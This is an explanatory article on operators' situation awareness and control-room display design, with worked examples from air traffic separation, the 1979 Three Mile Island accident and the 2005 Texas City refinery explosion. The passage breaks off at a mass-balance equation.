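# Situation Awareness and Control-Room Displays in Process Plants and Air Traffic Control

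## What plant operators and air traffic controllers must know, and what their displays show

Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and where it is heading. The term matters most in work where people cannot see what they control. Plant operators cannot see inside a running reactor, and controllers in a windowless air traffic centre cannot see the aircraft. They rely on displays, which often show something slightly different from what they need to know. A refinery's safety may depend on how much liquid has collected in a tower, and the safety of airspace depends on whether any two aircraft are about to come too close. The screen, however, mostly shows the present value of one instrument at a time.

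### The two jobs

Most of a refinery or chemical plant runs on automatic control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures one quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, and a computer compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. One person, the board operator or panel operator, watches many loops from a central control room, changes the set points, and takes over a valve by hand when a loop misbehaves. According to Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer*, this job split off from the field operator's as controls grew more complex and it became cheaper to keep one person in the control room. The two still depend on each other. The first task listed in *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET, is signalling other workers by telephone or radio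 to operate pumps, move valves and check temperatures, so some of the board operator's information comes from colleagues out in the plant.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which automation does the moment-to-moment control and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. *Automation*, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, lists six tasks for the supervisor: plan, program the computer, monitor it, diagnose problems, intervene, and learn from experience. On a quiet shift, operators mostly monitor, the task for which they get the least instruction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000) criticizes plants for advising operators to monitor everything while telling them little about how.

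Air traffic control is divided among tower, approach and en route controllers. Tower controllers handle the runways and the air close around an airport, much of it by looking out of the window. Approach controllers work from a radar room and handle traffic further out. American approach facilities cover airspace reaching 40 or 50 miles out and typically up to 10,000 feet, according to AVweb's *Close, but not Too Close*. En route controllers handle the airspace between and above these areas.

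Air traffic controllers' first duty is to keep aircraft apart. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's order for American controllers, sets the en route minimum at 5 nautical miles below 60,000 feet and 10 at or above it. The minimum drops to 3 miles in specially marked airspace below about 23,000 feet where the radar is good enough. Approach controllers generally use 3 miles near the antenna and 5 further away. On screens that merge several sensors, the letters ISR beside an aircraft mean that the minimum rises from 3 miles to 5. Aircraft closer together than the minimum need vertical spacing, which the magazine FLYING gives as 1,000 feet.

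An air traffic controller gives a pilot a heading, altitude or speed, the pilot or an autopilot carries out the instruction, and the controller must remember to check that it happened. The job closely resembles supervisory control of a process plant, except that a pilot, unlike a valve, can question an instruction.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements, level 2 is understanding what they mean for one's goals, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, identified what en route controllers need to know at each level. They replayed one or two real incidents to eight experienced controllers, who were then teaching at the FAA's academy. They interviewed each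 controller for an hour and a half about goals, the decisions behind each goal, and the knowledge needed to make those decisions.

At level 1, the list of what controllers must know includes each aircraft's identity, position, heading, altitude and groundspeed, the instructions it has received, and the weather. Level 2 includes the current distance between aircraft and how it compares with the required minimum, how far a flight has strayed from its assigned route, how a storm will affect the sector's workload, and the controller's confidence in the data. Level 3 includes an aircraft's future position, the separation along its route, and the new conflicts that a change of course might create.

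Endsley and Rodgers deliberately did not specify where the information would come from, and they noted that controllers may have to work out many of the higher-level items themselves. They added that a novice might match an expert at level 1 but be worse at combining the information. Their lists show what eight people, who had been away from live traffic for an average of eleven months, would ideally like to know, rather than what controllers actually keep in mind.

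Operators and controllers must also maintain their awareness over time. Endsley and Rodgers describe a controller who saw that two wide-bodied jets, a DC-10 and an L-1011, might conflict, but then became absorbed in secondary tasks and neither followed the pair nor mentioned them to the colleague who took over. One pilot avoided a collision with a last-minute manoeuvre that injured 24 people. Researchers dispute how to measure awareness and how much the concept explains, but the three levels are useful for distinguishing what a person needs to know from what a screen shows.

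### Why a reading is not the state that matters

A level gauge responds only to the liquid at its own tapping, and a radar return locates one aircraft. Operators and controllers must usually infer the goal-relevant state, the condition on which safety or output depends, from several such readings. Sometimes this state is a total, such as the contents of a tower, which depend on everything that has flowed in and out. Sometimes it lies in the future, as with two aircraft on crossing routes. It can also be a relation between readings. For example, a small flow through a pipe is unremarkable unless the valve on that pipe is shut.

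Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, make a general argument about which variables a display should show. A plant in good order obeys relations among its variables that follow from its construction and from physical law. A fault breaks at least one of them. To detect the fault, an operator has to see that a relation has broken, so the display must show every variable in that relation. If one is missing, the remaining readings may fit a normal plant and a faulty one equally well. Since nobody knows beforehand which relation will break, the display should cover all those that bear on the plant's goals. Vicente and Rasmussen caution that an operator may still overlook or misread information on the screen.

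The NRC reviewers give an example of a reading that isn't enough to identify a problem by itself. In one common type of reactor, a tank called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water under pressure. If the tank's water level falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the reactor may be leaking, the level control system may have failed, or the gauge may be wrong. Each of these problems calls for a different response from the operators.

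### The conventional display

Older control rooms gave each sensor its own dial on a wall panel, a scheme known as "one sensor, one indicator". Goodstein's *An Integrated Display Set for Process Operators* (1982) argued that designers should abandon this scheme to make full use of the computer, but many moved the same readings on to screens instead. The usual layout is a mimic display, a diagram of the pipes, tanks, pumps and valves with live values beside them. Control Engineering's *Methods and best practices to map displays to operator decisions* describes designers starting from the plant's piping drawings and adding a way to move between pages. SOE's *Control room* explains that the pages now come at four scales, from an overview of the whole process down to detail. A nuclear station can have hundreds or thousands of pages.

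A mimic is good for finding a pump and seeing whether it is running. The NRC reviewers acknowledge that the old wall was also useful, because everything stayed in one place and an experienced operator could scan the room and recognise a pattern. On screens, an operator who needs two values from different pages may have to remember one or write it down.

People also tend to overlook what a diagram omits. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate failure probabilities from a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. People who saw a tree with some branches missing tended to ignore the missing causes. Telling them to consider causes that weren't in the diagram reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it, and technical experts showed it as well.

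The alarm list is displayed alongside the mimic. Software adds a line to the list when a reading crosses a limit, so most alarms, like most indicators, concern one variable. A disturbance that spreads through a plant sets off many alarms. In September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, and the US Chemical Safety Board named the flood of alarms among the safety issues in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). According to a summary by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health specialists, the refinery's board operators received more than 3,700 alarms in the twelve hours before the fire, and up to 281 in ten minutes. According to the Chemical Safety Board's report, a person can respond to ten in ten minutes.

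An en route controller's main display is a map of the sector with a symbol for each aircraft. A data block attached to each symbol gives the flight's identity, altitude and speed in a few lines of text. The map is flat, and the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) points out that altitude appears only as digits, so the controller has to picture the third dimension mentally.

### A worked example: two aircraft 50 miles apart

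Two aircraft are in level flight at 35,000 feet. Aircraft A is at the origin of the map, flying east at 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). Aircraft B is 40 miles east and 30 miles south of A, at (40, −30), flying north at 7 miles a minute (420 knots). They are √(40² + 30²) = 50 miles apart, ten times the required minimum. Will they stay at least 5 miles apart?

Only relative motion matters. Seen from A, B starts at r = (40, −30) and moves with velocity v = (0, 7) − (8, 0) = (−8, 7). After t minutes B's relative position is r + vt, and the squared distance is

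|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|².

This is a parabola in t, with its lowest point at t = −(r·v)/|v|². Since r·v = (40 × −8) + (−30 × 7) = −530 and |v|² = 64 + 49 = 113, the closest approach is at t = 530/113, or about 4.7 minutes. B's relative position is then about (2.5, 2.8), and the distance is about 3.8 miles. The two aircraft are inside the 5-mile minimum for about 37 seconds.

| Minutes from now | Distance apart (nautical miles) |
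|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 8.2 |
| 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 |

Both data blocks look normal, and neither shows that the aircraft will come within 3.8 miles of each other. A controller who checked the spacing only when each aircraft crossed the other's track would also miss the violation. When B crosses A's track, A is still 5.7 miles short of the crossing point. When A reaches that point, B is exactly 5 miles past it. Both distances meet the 5-mile minimum, but the aircraft come closer than that between the two crossings.

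Small differences in speed also affect how close the aircraft come to each other. If B flew at 450 knots instead of 420, they would pass 5.5 miles apart, which is legal, but at 360 knots they would collide.

A sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs, but controllers don't calculate whether each pair will conflict. They can rule out pairs at different altitudes or on diverging courses at a glance, and the National Research Council cites evidence that experienced controllers may see a conflict directly, as one event involving several aircraft. Controllers also receive automatic alerts of projected losses of separation.

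### Skills, rules and knowledge

How much effort a crossing like this one takes depends largely on how familiar it is. The standard account of this comes from Jens Rasmussen, Vicente's co-author, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) recounts that he had helped design a reactor control room and had studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised and needs no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour responds to a cue with a stored rule or procedure that has worked before. Knowledge-based behaviour takes over when no rule fits, and the person has to form a goal, reason from an understanding of how the system works, and test a plan mentally or by trial.

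Rasmussen uses a flowmeter to show how an operator can treat the same instrument as a signal, a sign or a symbol. An operator who is holding a flow steady treats the needle as a signal and corrects its drift from the set point, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane. The needle is a sign when it triggers a rule. The operator adjusts the flow if the valve is open and the flow is off target, and recalibrates the meter if the valve is shut and the meter doesn't read zero. If the meter still shows a flow after recalibration, with the valve still shut, the rules no longer help. The operator then has to treat the same reading as a symbol, a fact about the plant to reason from, and may suspect a leak.

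The National Research Council notes that an event a veteran controller handles by rule may require problem-solving from one new to the sector. But some events are new to everyone, and Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how familiar they are to operators and whether designers foresaw them. Operators meet familiar events often and have the skills to handle them. Designers have foreseen some of the rare events and supplied procedures or automatic protection for them. Other rare events are unforeseen, because designers work from a set of representative accidents that can't cover every case. Operators have no rule for these events and must improvise, which requires knowledge-based behaviour.

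Vicente and Rasmussen call unfamiliar, unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They rely partly on a review at Rasmussen's laboratory of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, which traced the errors to unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. A sample of accidents can't show how often operators improvise successfully, so it is a poor guide to the odds in any one emergency. It does suggest that help would be most valuable in unfamiliar situations.

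Reasoning is slow, and its errors can be large. In an early experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of them got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the spread of the answers was over ten times as wide. An operator in an unforeseen emergency has to reason under time pressure, using instruments that designers chose for the emergencies they foresaw. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, an operator named Frederick told Congress, "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications". He had interpreted a gauge using an emergency procedure based on the accidents considered in the plant's design. No procedure had been written for what was happening, and Faust, a fellow operator, described the crew as still trying to determine which one to follow.

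## The Three Mile Island control room, 1979

The gauge that Frederick misread measured the water level in the pressurizer of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Metropolitan Edison's plant in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg. In this kind of reactor, pumps push water through the hot core and on to steam generators, where it heats a second loop of water that boils and drives the turbine. The water touching the core must stay liquid at around 600°F, which requires high pressure, normally about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). The pressurizer maintains that pressure with a cushion of steam at the top of its tank, the only steam that should be in the loop.

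A relief valve on the pressurizer lets steam out if the pressure climbs too high. If it sticks open, operators can close off the pipe with a second valve, the block valve. On 28 March 1979 the relief valve stuck open, and no one closed the block valve for more than two hours.

### The first eight minutes

At 4 a.m. Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were at the panels. Their shift supervisor, William Zewe, was in a glass-walled office behind them, and the foreman, Fred Scheimann, was out in the plant, where workers were clearing a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the steam generators' water. Water had probably leaked into the air line that operated the equipment's valves. The valves closed, and the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped.

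At first the plant responded as its designers intended. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Because less heat was leaving the reactor's water, it expanded, the pressure rose to 2,255 psi and the relief valve opened. After eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, leaving only radioactive decay to heat the core, at about 6 per cent of the earlier rate. The pressure then fell, and at about 13 seconds it passed 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed. A red light on the panel went out, but the valve was still open.

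The light was lit by the electrical signal that opens the valve, so it went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed. Its label read "Light on – RC-RV2 open", so the crew took a dark light to mean a closed valve. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, point out that this broke a rule in the American military's design standard. The rule forbids using an unlit lamp to show that an action is complete, and it requires a change on a display to reflect a change in the equipment rather than the operation of a control.

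The control room originally had no indicator for this valve, according to a draft chapter that Cornell (1979) sent out for comment as staff director of the Special Inquiry Group, an investigation that the NRC set up under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. Metropolitan Edison added the light after the valve failed open during a shutdown on 29 March 1978, almost a year before the accident.

The crew now watched the pressurizer level, as they had been trained to. It dropped to 158 inches in the first few seconds and then began to climb. At two minutes the pressure had fallen to 1,640 psi, and two large emergency pumps started automatically, pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. At three and a half minutes the level passed 260 inches, the normal upper limit on a 400-inch scale.

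Frederick took this to mean that the pumps were overfilling the system. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer "go solid", or fill completely with water. Water barely compresses, so without the steam cushion a small change in its volume causes a large swing in pressure. About four and a half minutes into the accident, Frederick stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began draining more water through the let-down line, which removes coolant during normal operation.

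Eight minutes into the accident, someone noticed that no water was reaching the steam generators. The emergency feed pumps had started at the beginning, and an operator had checked that they were running, but a closed valve blocked each line. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hung over one light, and investigators never learned why the operator missed the other. Faust opened the valves. The delay did not significantly harm the core, but the steam generators had already boiled dry. Malone and colleagues found that restoring them and the equipment around them occupied Zewe and one of the two operators until about an hour into the accident.

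### Why the level rose as the water drained away

The pressurizer gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer, but the crew wanted to know how much water was in the whole system. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so operators had to infer it.

The inference is sound as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid. Call the volume of the reactor vessel and its pipes R, the volume of any steam inside them S, and the volume of water in the pressurizer P. The total volume of water is then

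W = R − S + P.

R is fixed. If S is zero, any change in W appears as the same change in P, and the gauge is a good measure of the total. Once steam forms in the reactor, the change in the gauge is

ΔP = ΔW + ΔS.

If 2,000 gallons leak out while bubbles displace 3,000 gallons, the pressurizer gains 1,000 gallons. An operator who assumes there are no bubbles concludes that the system has gained water.

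The water level in the pressurizer rose at first because the emergency pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the open valve, and because the water warmed and expanded after the steam generators ran dry. At about five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles, which engineers call voids, pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, whose steam was escaping through the open valve. An hour into the accident, the level gauge was moving between 375 and 390 inches out of 400.

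In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons left through the relief valve and the let-down line, over a third of what the system held. The emergency pumps at full flow could have replaced water three times as fast as this average loss of 320 gallons a minute. After the crew cut them back, the net flow into the reactor averaged about 70 gallons a minute by Malone and colleagues' estimate, and about 25 by Cornell's. Both are far below the minimum design flow in the plant's emergency procedure, 250 gallons a minute for each injection line. The inquiry's staff warned that the surviving data did not permit a definitive water balance.

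### The margin to boiling

The boiling point of water depends on its pressure. The margin to boiling is the difference between the boiling point and the water's actual temperature, and an operator can use it to judge how close the reactor is to making steam where there should be none. Calculating it requires a pressure reading, a temperature reading and a steam table, which lists boiling points at different pressures.

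The pressures in the table below come from the plant's settings and the records of that morning, except for the third, which is the pressure at which water boils at 580°F. That was about the plant's average coolant temperature in normal operation. The table assumes the temperature stayed there, a simplification that fits the accident reasonably well because the temperature levelled off while the pressure kept falling.

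| Time | Pressure (psi) | Boiling point | Margin for water at 580°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 2,155 | 647°F | 67°F |
| 2 minutes | 1,640 | 609°F | 29°F |
| About 5½ minutes | 1,310 | 580°F | 0 |
| 1 hour | 1,100–1,200 | 558–569°F | 0 |

In the last row the water had cooled to its own boiling point, as boiling water does, so the margin stayed at zero. (Water leaving the core at full power was hotter than the average, above 600°F, and its normal margin was nearer 40°F.)

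The reading on a meter showing this number would have fallen by more than half by the time the emergency pumps started, and it would have reached zero about a minute after Frederick cut them back. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, noted in its report that the control room had displays of pressure and of temperature but none that combined them.

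The margin would have shown that the pressurizer gauge was no longer reliable, because S in the equation was no longer zero. It would not have shown how much water was left. Once the reactor contains both water and steam, the margin stays at zero whether the system has lost a twentieth of its water or a third.

### Where the contrary evidence was

Steam from the relief valve ran down a tailpipe into a drain tank on the floor of the containment building. A valve stuck open should heat the pipe and fill the tank, and instruments measured both. The plant's procedure for a failed pressurizer listed high readings from these instruments as symptoms.

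The tank's gauges were behind the main panels, about 50 feet from the operators, and showed only the present value. Between ten and fifteen minutes into the accident, an operator walked round and found the tank full. Soon afterwards its safety disc burst, and a supervisor from Unit 1, the neighbouring reactor, found the tank apparently empty. The crew correctly concluded that the disc had failed, but they thought the cause was harmless. A safety valve beside the relief valve had been leaking since the previous autumn, and operators had been pumping out the tank about once a shift. They assumed the tank had already been nearly full and that one brief opening of the relief valve had overfilled it. A chart of the tank's level and pressure over the previous quarter of an hour would have shown whether the steam had come in a single burst or a continuous flow.

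The same leak also made the tailpipe temperature misleading. The pipe had been running at about 180°F for months, although one procedure required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. During the accident it reached 285°F, which Zewe took for heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The operators also seem to have believed that a stuck valve would heat the pipe to more than 500°F, so 285°F looked mild. But steam cools sharply when it expands through a narrow opening into a low-pressure pipe. Cornell's draft puts the highest temperature possible there at about 300°F, so the reading was close to the maximum.

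The alarms were little help. The control room had more than 750 of them, in no order of priority, and about 100 went off in the first few minutes. If the operators had silenced the horn, they would also have lost information about which alarms had come on and which had cleared, so they left it sounding for some time. A printer kept a record, but it typed one line every four seconds and at one point was over two hours behind. Operators could bring it up to date only by erasing everything waiting to print. A year before the accident, Frederick had complained in writing to a manager that the alarm system was "so poorly designed that it contributes little in the analysis of a casualty".

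Other signs also indicated that the reactor was losing coolant. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the containment building's sump, and Frederick later learned that the water was more than six feet deep. At 4:20 the neutron count in the core was higher than it should have been, because steam was displacing water there. Shortly after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators followed their instructions for a vibrating pump and shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core.

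By then the operators had a theory for the water on the floor. The level in one steam generator had kept rising after they shut its feed valves, which suggested a leak from the reactor into the generator. They isolated the generator, and the pressure in the containment building dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm their theory.

George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low. He did not recognize the cause at the time.

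Somebody closed the block valve at 6:18 or 6:22, depending on the account. Cornell's draft credits a supervisor arriving for the next shift, who saw that the relief valve's tailpipe was at 229°F, about 25 degrees hotter than the pipe from the safety valve beside it. The reactor maker's representative recalled asking about the valve on a conference call. Frederick testified at one point that an incoming supervisor suggested closing the valve, and at another that the crew had run out of ideas. Reactor pressure began to rise, but nobody restored full emergency injection for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water.

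### What the Essex Corporation found

In August 1979 the NRC hired the Essex Corporation, a human factors firm in Virginia, on behalf of the Special Inquiry Group. Malone and colleagues at Essex examined how far the control room, the procedures and the training had caused the operators' errors. They studied the first 150 minutes of the accident, until the core was becoming uncovered.

The team built a full-size mock-up of the control room from 280 exact-scale photographs mounted on foam board. The men on duty directed a walk-through of their actions and positions, which let the team check its minute-by-minute reconstruction. The team also examined the control room's design records, compared the room with those at two plants of the same age, assessed the training, and scored the panels against the criteria used for military equipment.

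The panel sections for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the steam side of the plant failed 91 per cent of the applicable criteria for displays and 68 per cent of those for labels. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had themselves made about 800 changes to the labels. At the two comparison plants, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, designers had planned the panels around the operator's work, and the team judged those panels better.

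A score of this kind measures how far a panel departs from a standard, and most of the criteria the panel failed had no traceable part in the accident. The more useful half of the study traces particular decisions to what the operators had in front of them. It traces the failure to close the block valve to the light, the lack of any instrument for flow in the tailpipe, the position of the drain-tank gauges, and labels that did not match the names in the procedures. It traces the cut in emergency injection to the light again and to the lack of any measure of the water around the core. The reconstruction depended partly on the memories of men who by then knew what had gone wrong, although the plant's records fixed the times of many events.

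The study also blames faults in procedures and training that a redesigned panel would not have fixed. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant described a fall in both pressure and pressurizer level, but that morning only the pressure fell. The procedures gave no guidance on when an operator could override the emergency pumps. Operators spent only 5 per cent of their training time on a simulator, although diagnosing faults was the skill they most needed. The training programme nonetheless fully met government standards.

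The team concluded that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies" and put them down to equipment, presentation of information, procedures and training.

### How much of it was operator error

The NRC's inspection office had already investigated and attributed the crew's actions to operator error. There is a reasonable case for this, since the crew could read every instrument they needed, though not always from where they stood. Cornell's draft concedes that they could in theory have recognized from this information that the valve was open, and a colleague who had just arrived apparently did so from two temperature readings. Leaving the emergency pumps alone would have prevented serious damage even if nobody had found the leak.

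The Kemeny Commission accepted that last point but argued that it did not explain the accident's fundamental causes. The commission listed deficient training, confusing procedures, a control room unsuited to accidents, and warnings from earlier incidents that never reached the operators. It judged that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

The crew's examination results support the Commission. Zewe had scored highest of the plant's operators in the latest requalification examinations, and the two control room operators whose scores survive were in the upper half. It is hard to argue that a stronger crew from the same training programme would have done better.

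The best evidence comes from an earlier accident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and the crew shut off the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, describes the plant and its operators as behaving almost identically to those at Three Mile Island for the first twenty minutes, until an operator named Mike Derivan realized what was wrong. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so its core had much less heat to shed and the crew had more time. Two crews at different companies made the same mistake when they met the same combination of readings, which suggests a shared cause.

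The whole industry and the NRC mistakenly treated pressurizer level as a measure of the water in the reactor, though some people knew better. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, after an incident at Davis-Besse, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memorandum urging the company to give operators clear instructions, but none followed. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority asked the company how operators would respond to a rising level and a falling pressure. The company took nine months to reply and did not pass the concern on to its customers. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Metropolitan Edison believed that the water in Unit 2 had reached boiling point during an incident in 1978, but it did not stress to its operators that this was dangerous.

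The blame can't be divided neatly between the display, training and ignored warnings, because any one of several changes would probably have been enough to prevent the core damage. As Cornell's draft argues, if an indicator had sensed the valve's real position, the crew would probably have closed the block valve before the core was damaged. Following the memorandum's advice would have kept the pumps running whether or not anyone found the leak. Passing on that advice would have been by far the cheapest change and, given the evidence from 1977, the most obviously overdue.

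But the advice would have protected operators only against the pattern of readings that someone had already encountered. A margin-to-boiling meter responds to boiling from any cause, including causes that no procedure covers. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays of physical relations, such as the balance of water entering and leaving a system, for such situations. Operators would still have needed training to use the meter. They knew in general terms what it meant for the coolant to reach boiling point, but nobody had trained them specifically in its dangers. They had also explained away a hot tailpipe, a full drain tank and six feet of water in the sump, and they might have done the same with a meter showing no margin to boiling.

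### What regulators required, and whether it helped

The NRC began ordering changes within months. Plants had to install instruments that detect the actual position of each relief valve or the flow through it. Pressurized-water plants also had to install a subcooling meter, which shows the margin to boiling. In November 1980 the agency issued a longer list of requirements. Every licensee had to review its control room for human factors faults and correct them. The agency also called for a safety parameter display system, which gathers in one place the few readings that bear on five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the coolant system intact, containing radioactivity and protecting the containment building. It wanted better instruments for detecting an inadequately cooled core, and many plants added one that measures the water level in the reactor vessel.

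By then GPU Service Corporation, part of Metropolitan Edison's parent group, had reviewed the control room of the undamaged reactor next door. *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) was finished before the NRC had an approved guide for such work. The reviewers, who included Thomas Sheridan, built a full-size mock-up. To test emergencies, they described symptoms to operators at the pace of a real fault and watched how the operators decided which procedure applied. They were especially interested in small leaks, whose symptoms might not match the written procedures.

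Unit 1 had fewer than 350 main process alarms, while other plants often had 700 to 1,000, and almost no alarms were lit in normal operation. Its faults included cramped labels and identical pistol-grip handles on neighbouring switches for pumps and circuit breakers. Stick-on maintenance tags also hid the position of the valve they marked, much as the tag in Unit 2 had hidden a feedwater light. The reviewers thought that nearly all the general faults could be corrected without replacing whole panels. The company had an interest in that conclusion, since the review supported its testimony in a licensing case where opponents had challenged the control room's design. But the Kemeny Commission also thought that a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have helped considerably in Unit 2.

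It is harder to establish whether the required equipment improved operators' performance. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the NRC and the industry changed procedures, simulators, staffing and training in the same years as the displays, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated using the accident record. The NRC audited the new safety displays during the 1980s and found that many did not fully meet its requirements, but these audits did not measure whether the displays helped crews diagnose faults.

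In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost all feedwater to its steam generators, as Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had for the first eight minutes of its accident. Both channels of Davis-Besse's safety parameter display were already out of order, and the crew recovered the plant using the conventional panels.

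## The overfilled tower at Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, a crew at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, who had no instrument for the total amount of water in the reactor, they had a level gauge, but it covered only the bottom 9 feet of the tower. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in and took almost none out, while the gauge showed a slowly falling level. Liquid eventually ran out of the top, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

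The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the morning in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Its investigators conducted 370 interviews, tested the instruments, and reviewed five years of control-room data covering 19 start-ups of the same tower.

### A start-up with the outlet shut

The tower separated raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons used partly in petrol, into a light and a heavy product. Pumps fed raffinate in near the middle. Liquid from the bottom circulated through a furnace and back into the tower, so the light part rose as vapour and left at the top. The heavy part left at the bottom through a valve that controlled the liquid level. The written start-up procedure required operators to fill the bottom until the level transmitter read 50 per cent, then put that valve on automatic so that heavy raffinate flowed to storage.

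An operator on the night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. from a small control room near the unit. A high-level alarm came on at 3:09, when the liquid reached 7.6 feet, and stayed on for the rest of the start-up. A second alarm on a separate switch should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did. The operator stopped when the transmitter read 99 per cent, which should have meant just under 9 feet, but the true level was 13.3 feet.

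The night lead operator went home about an hour early. The logbook entry for the unit read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The board operator who took over in the central control room at six understood this to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and piping.

Managers at a morning meeting believed the storage tanks were full, so they understood that the start-up would not go ahead, but nobody told the crew. The lead operator believed he had said to keep the light raffinate out of its usual tanks, but the board operator believed he had been told not to send the heavy raffinate to storage, and he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. Feed resumed at 9:51, and by 10:10 it was running at 20,000 barrels a day.

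The board operator knew the valve was shut. He thought this was safe as long as the level stayed within the transmitter's range, and he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. The reading fell from 97 per cent at the restart to about 80 per cent by 12:42.

At 12:41 the pressure in the tower reached 33 psi because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which they had seen in earlier start-ups, and vented some gas. The board operator was also worried that no heavy raffinate was leaving. He started to open the valve at 12:42, and liquid began to flow out at 12:59.

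Draining the tower at this point made the overflow more likely in the short run. The hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, and the feed quickly reached 260°F. The liquid in the tower expanded and vapour bubbles began to collect in it, so the level kept rising even though the total contents had started to fall.

At 1:14 the liquid spilled into a pipe at the top that ran 148 feet down to the relief valves. A column of raffinate that high adds about 43 psi to the tower's own pressure of 21 psi, and the valves were set to open at 40 to 42. In six minutes they released nearly 52,000 gallons into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm failed too. Witnesses saw liquid shooting about 20 feet above the stack. At 1:20, with feed still running into the tower, the vapour caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck.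 All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of them 121 feet from the drum.

### Why the reading fell as the tower filled

The transmitter worked by buoyancy. A solid body called a displacer hung in the liquid, and the instrument measured how much of the displacer's weight the liquid supported. As the level climbed the displacer, the liquid supported more of its weight. Once the liquid covered the displacer, a further rise did not change the support, which then depended only on the liquid's density.

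The CSB tested the instrument in three fluids and found that, when submerged, it read 100 per cent at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. For any other liquid covering it, the reading was therefore

reading = 100% × (specific gravity ÷ 0.705).

Raffinate at ordinary temperatures has a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives a transmitter reading of 95 per cent. At 300°F, the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the specific gravity is about 0.55, which gives 78 per cent. The transmitter read 78 per cent at 1:04, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. The reading had fallen all morning because the liquid was getting hotter and less dense.

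Technicians should have calibrated the transmitter for hot raffinate, but its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower had a different use. With correct calibration, the reading would have stayed at the top of the scale, showing that the liquid was above 9 feet but not whether it was at 10 feet or 100.

The other means of checking the level had also failed. The second alarm's switch had worn and misaligned parts, and the board operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for seeing the level directly, had been unreadable for years because of residue.

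### The mass balance

He could still have worked out the level from the flows. Matter doesn't appear or vanish inside a tower, so the change in its contents equals what has gone in minus what has come out, added up over time:

M(t) = M(0) + ∫ (F_in − F_out) dt.

M is the amount of liquid in the tower, and F_in and F_out are the flows in and out. When the flows are steady, the integral is their difference multiplied by the elapsed time.

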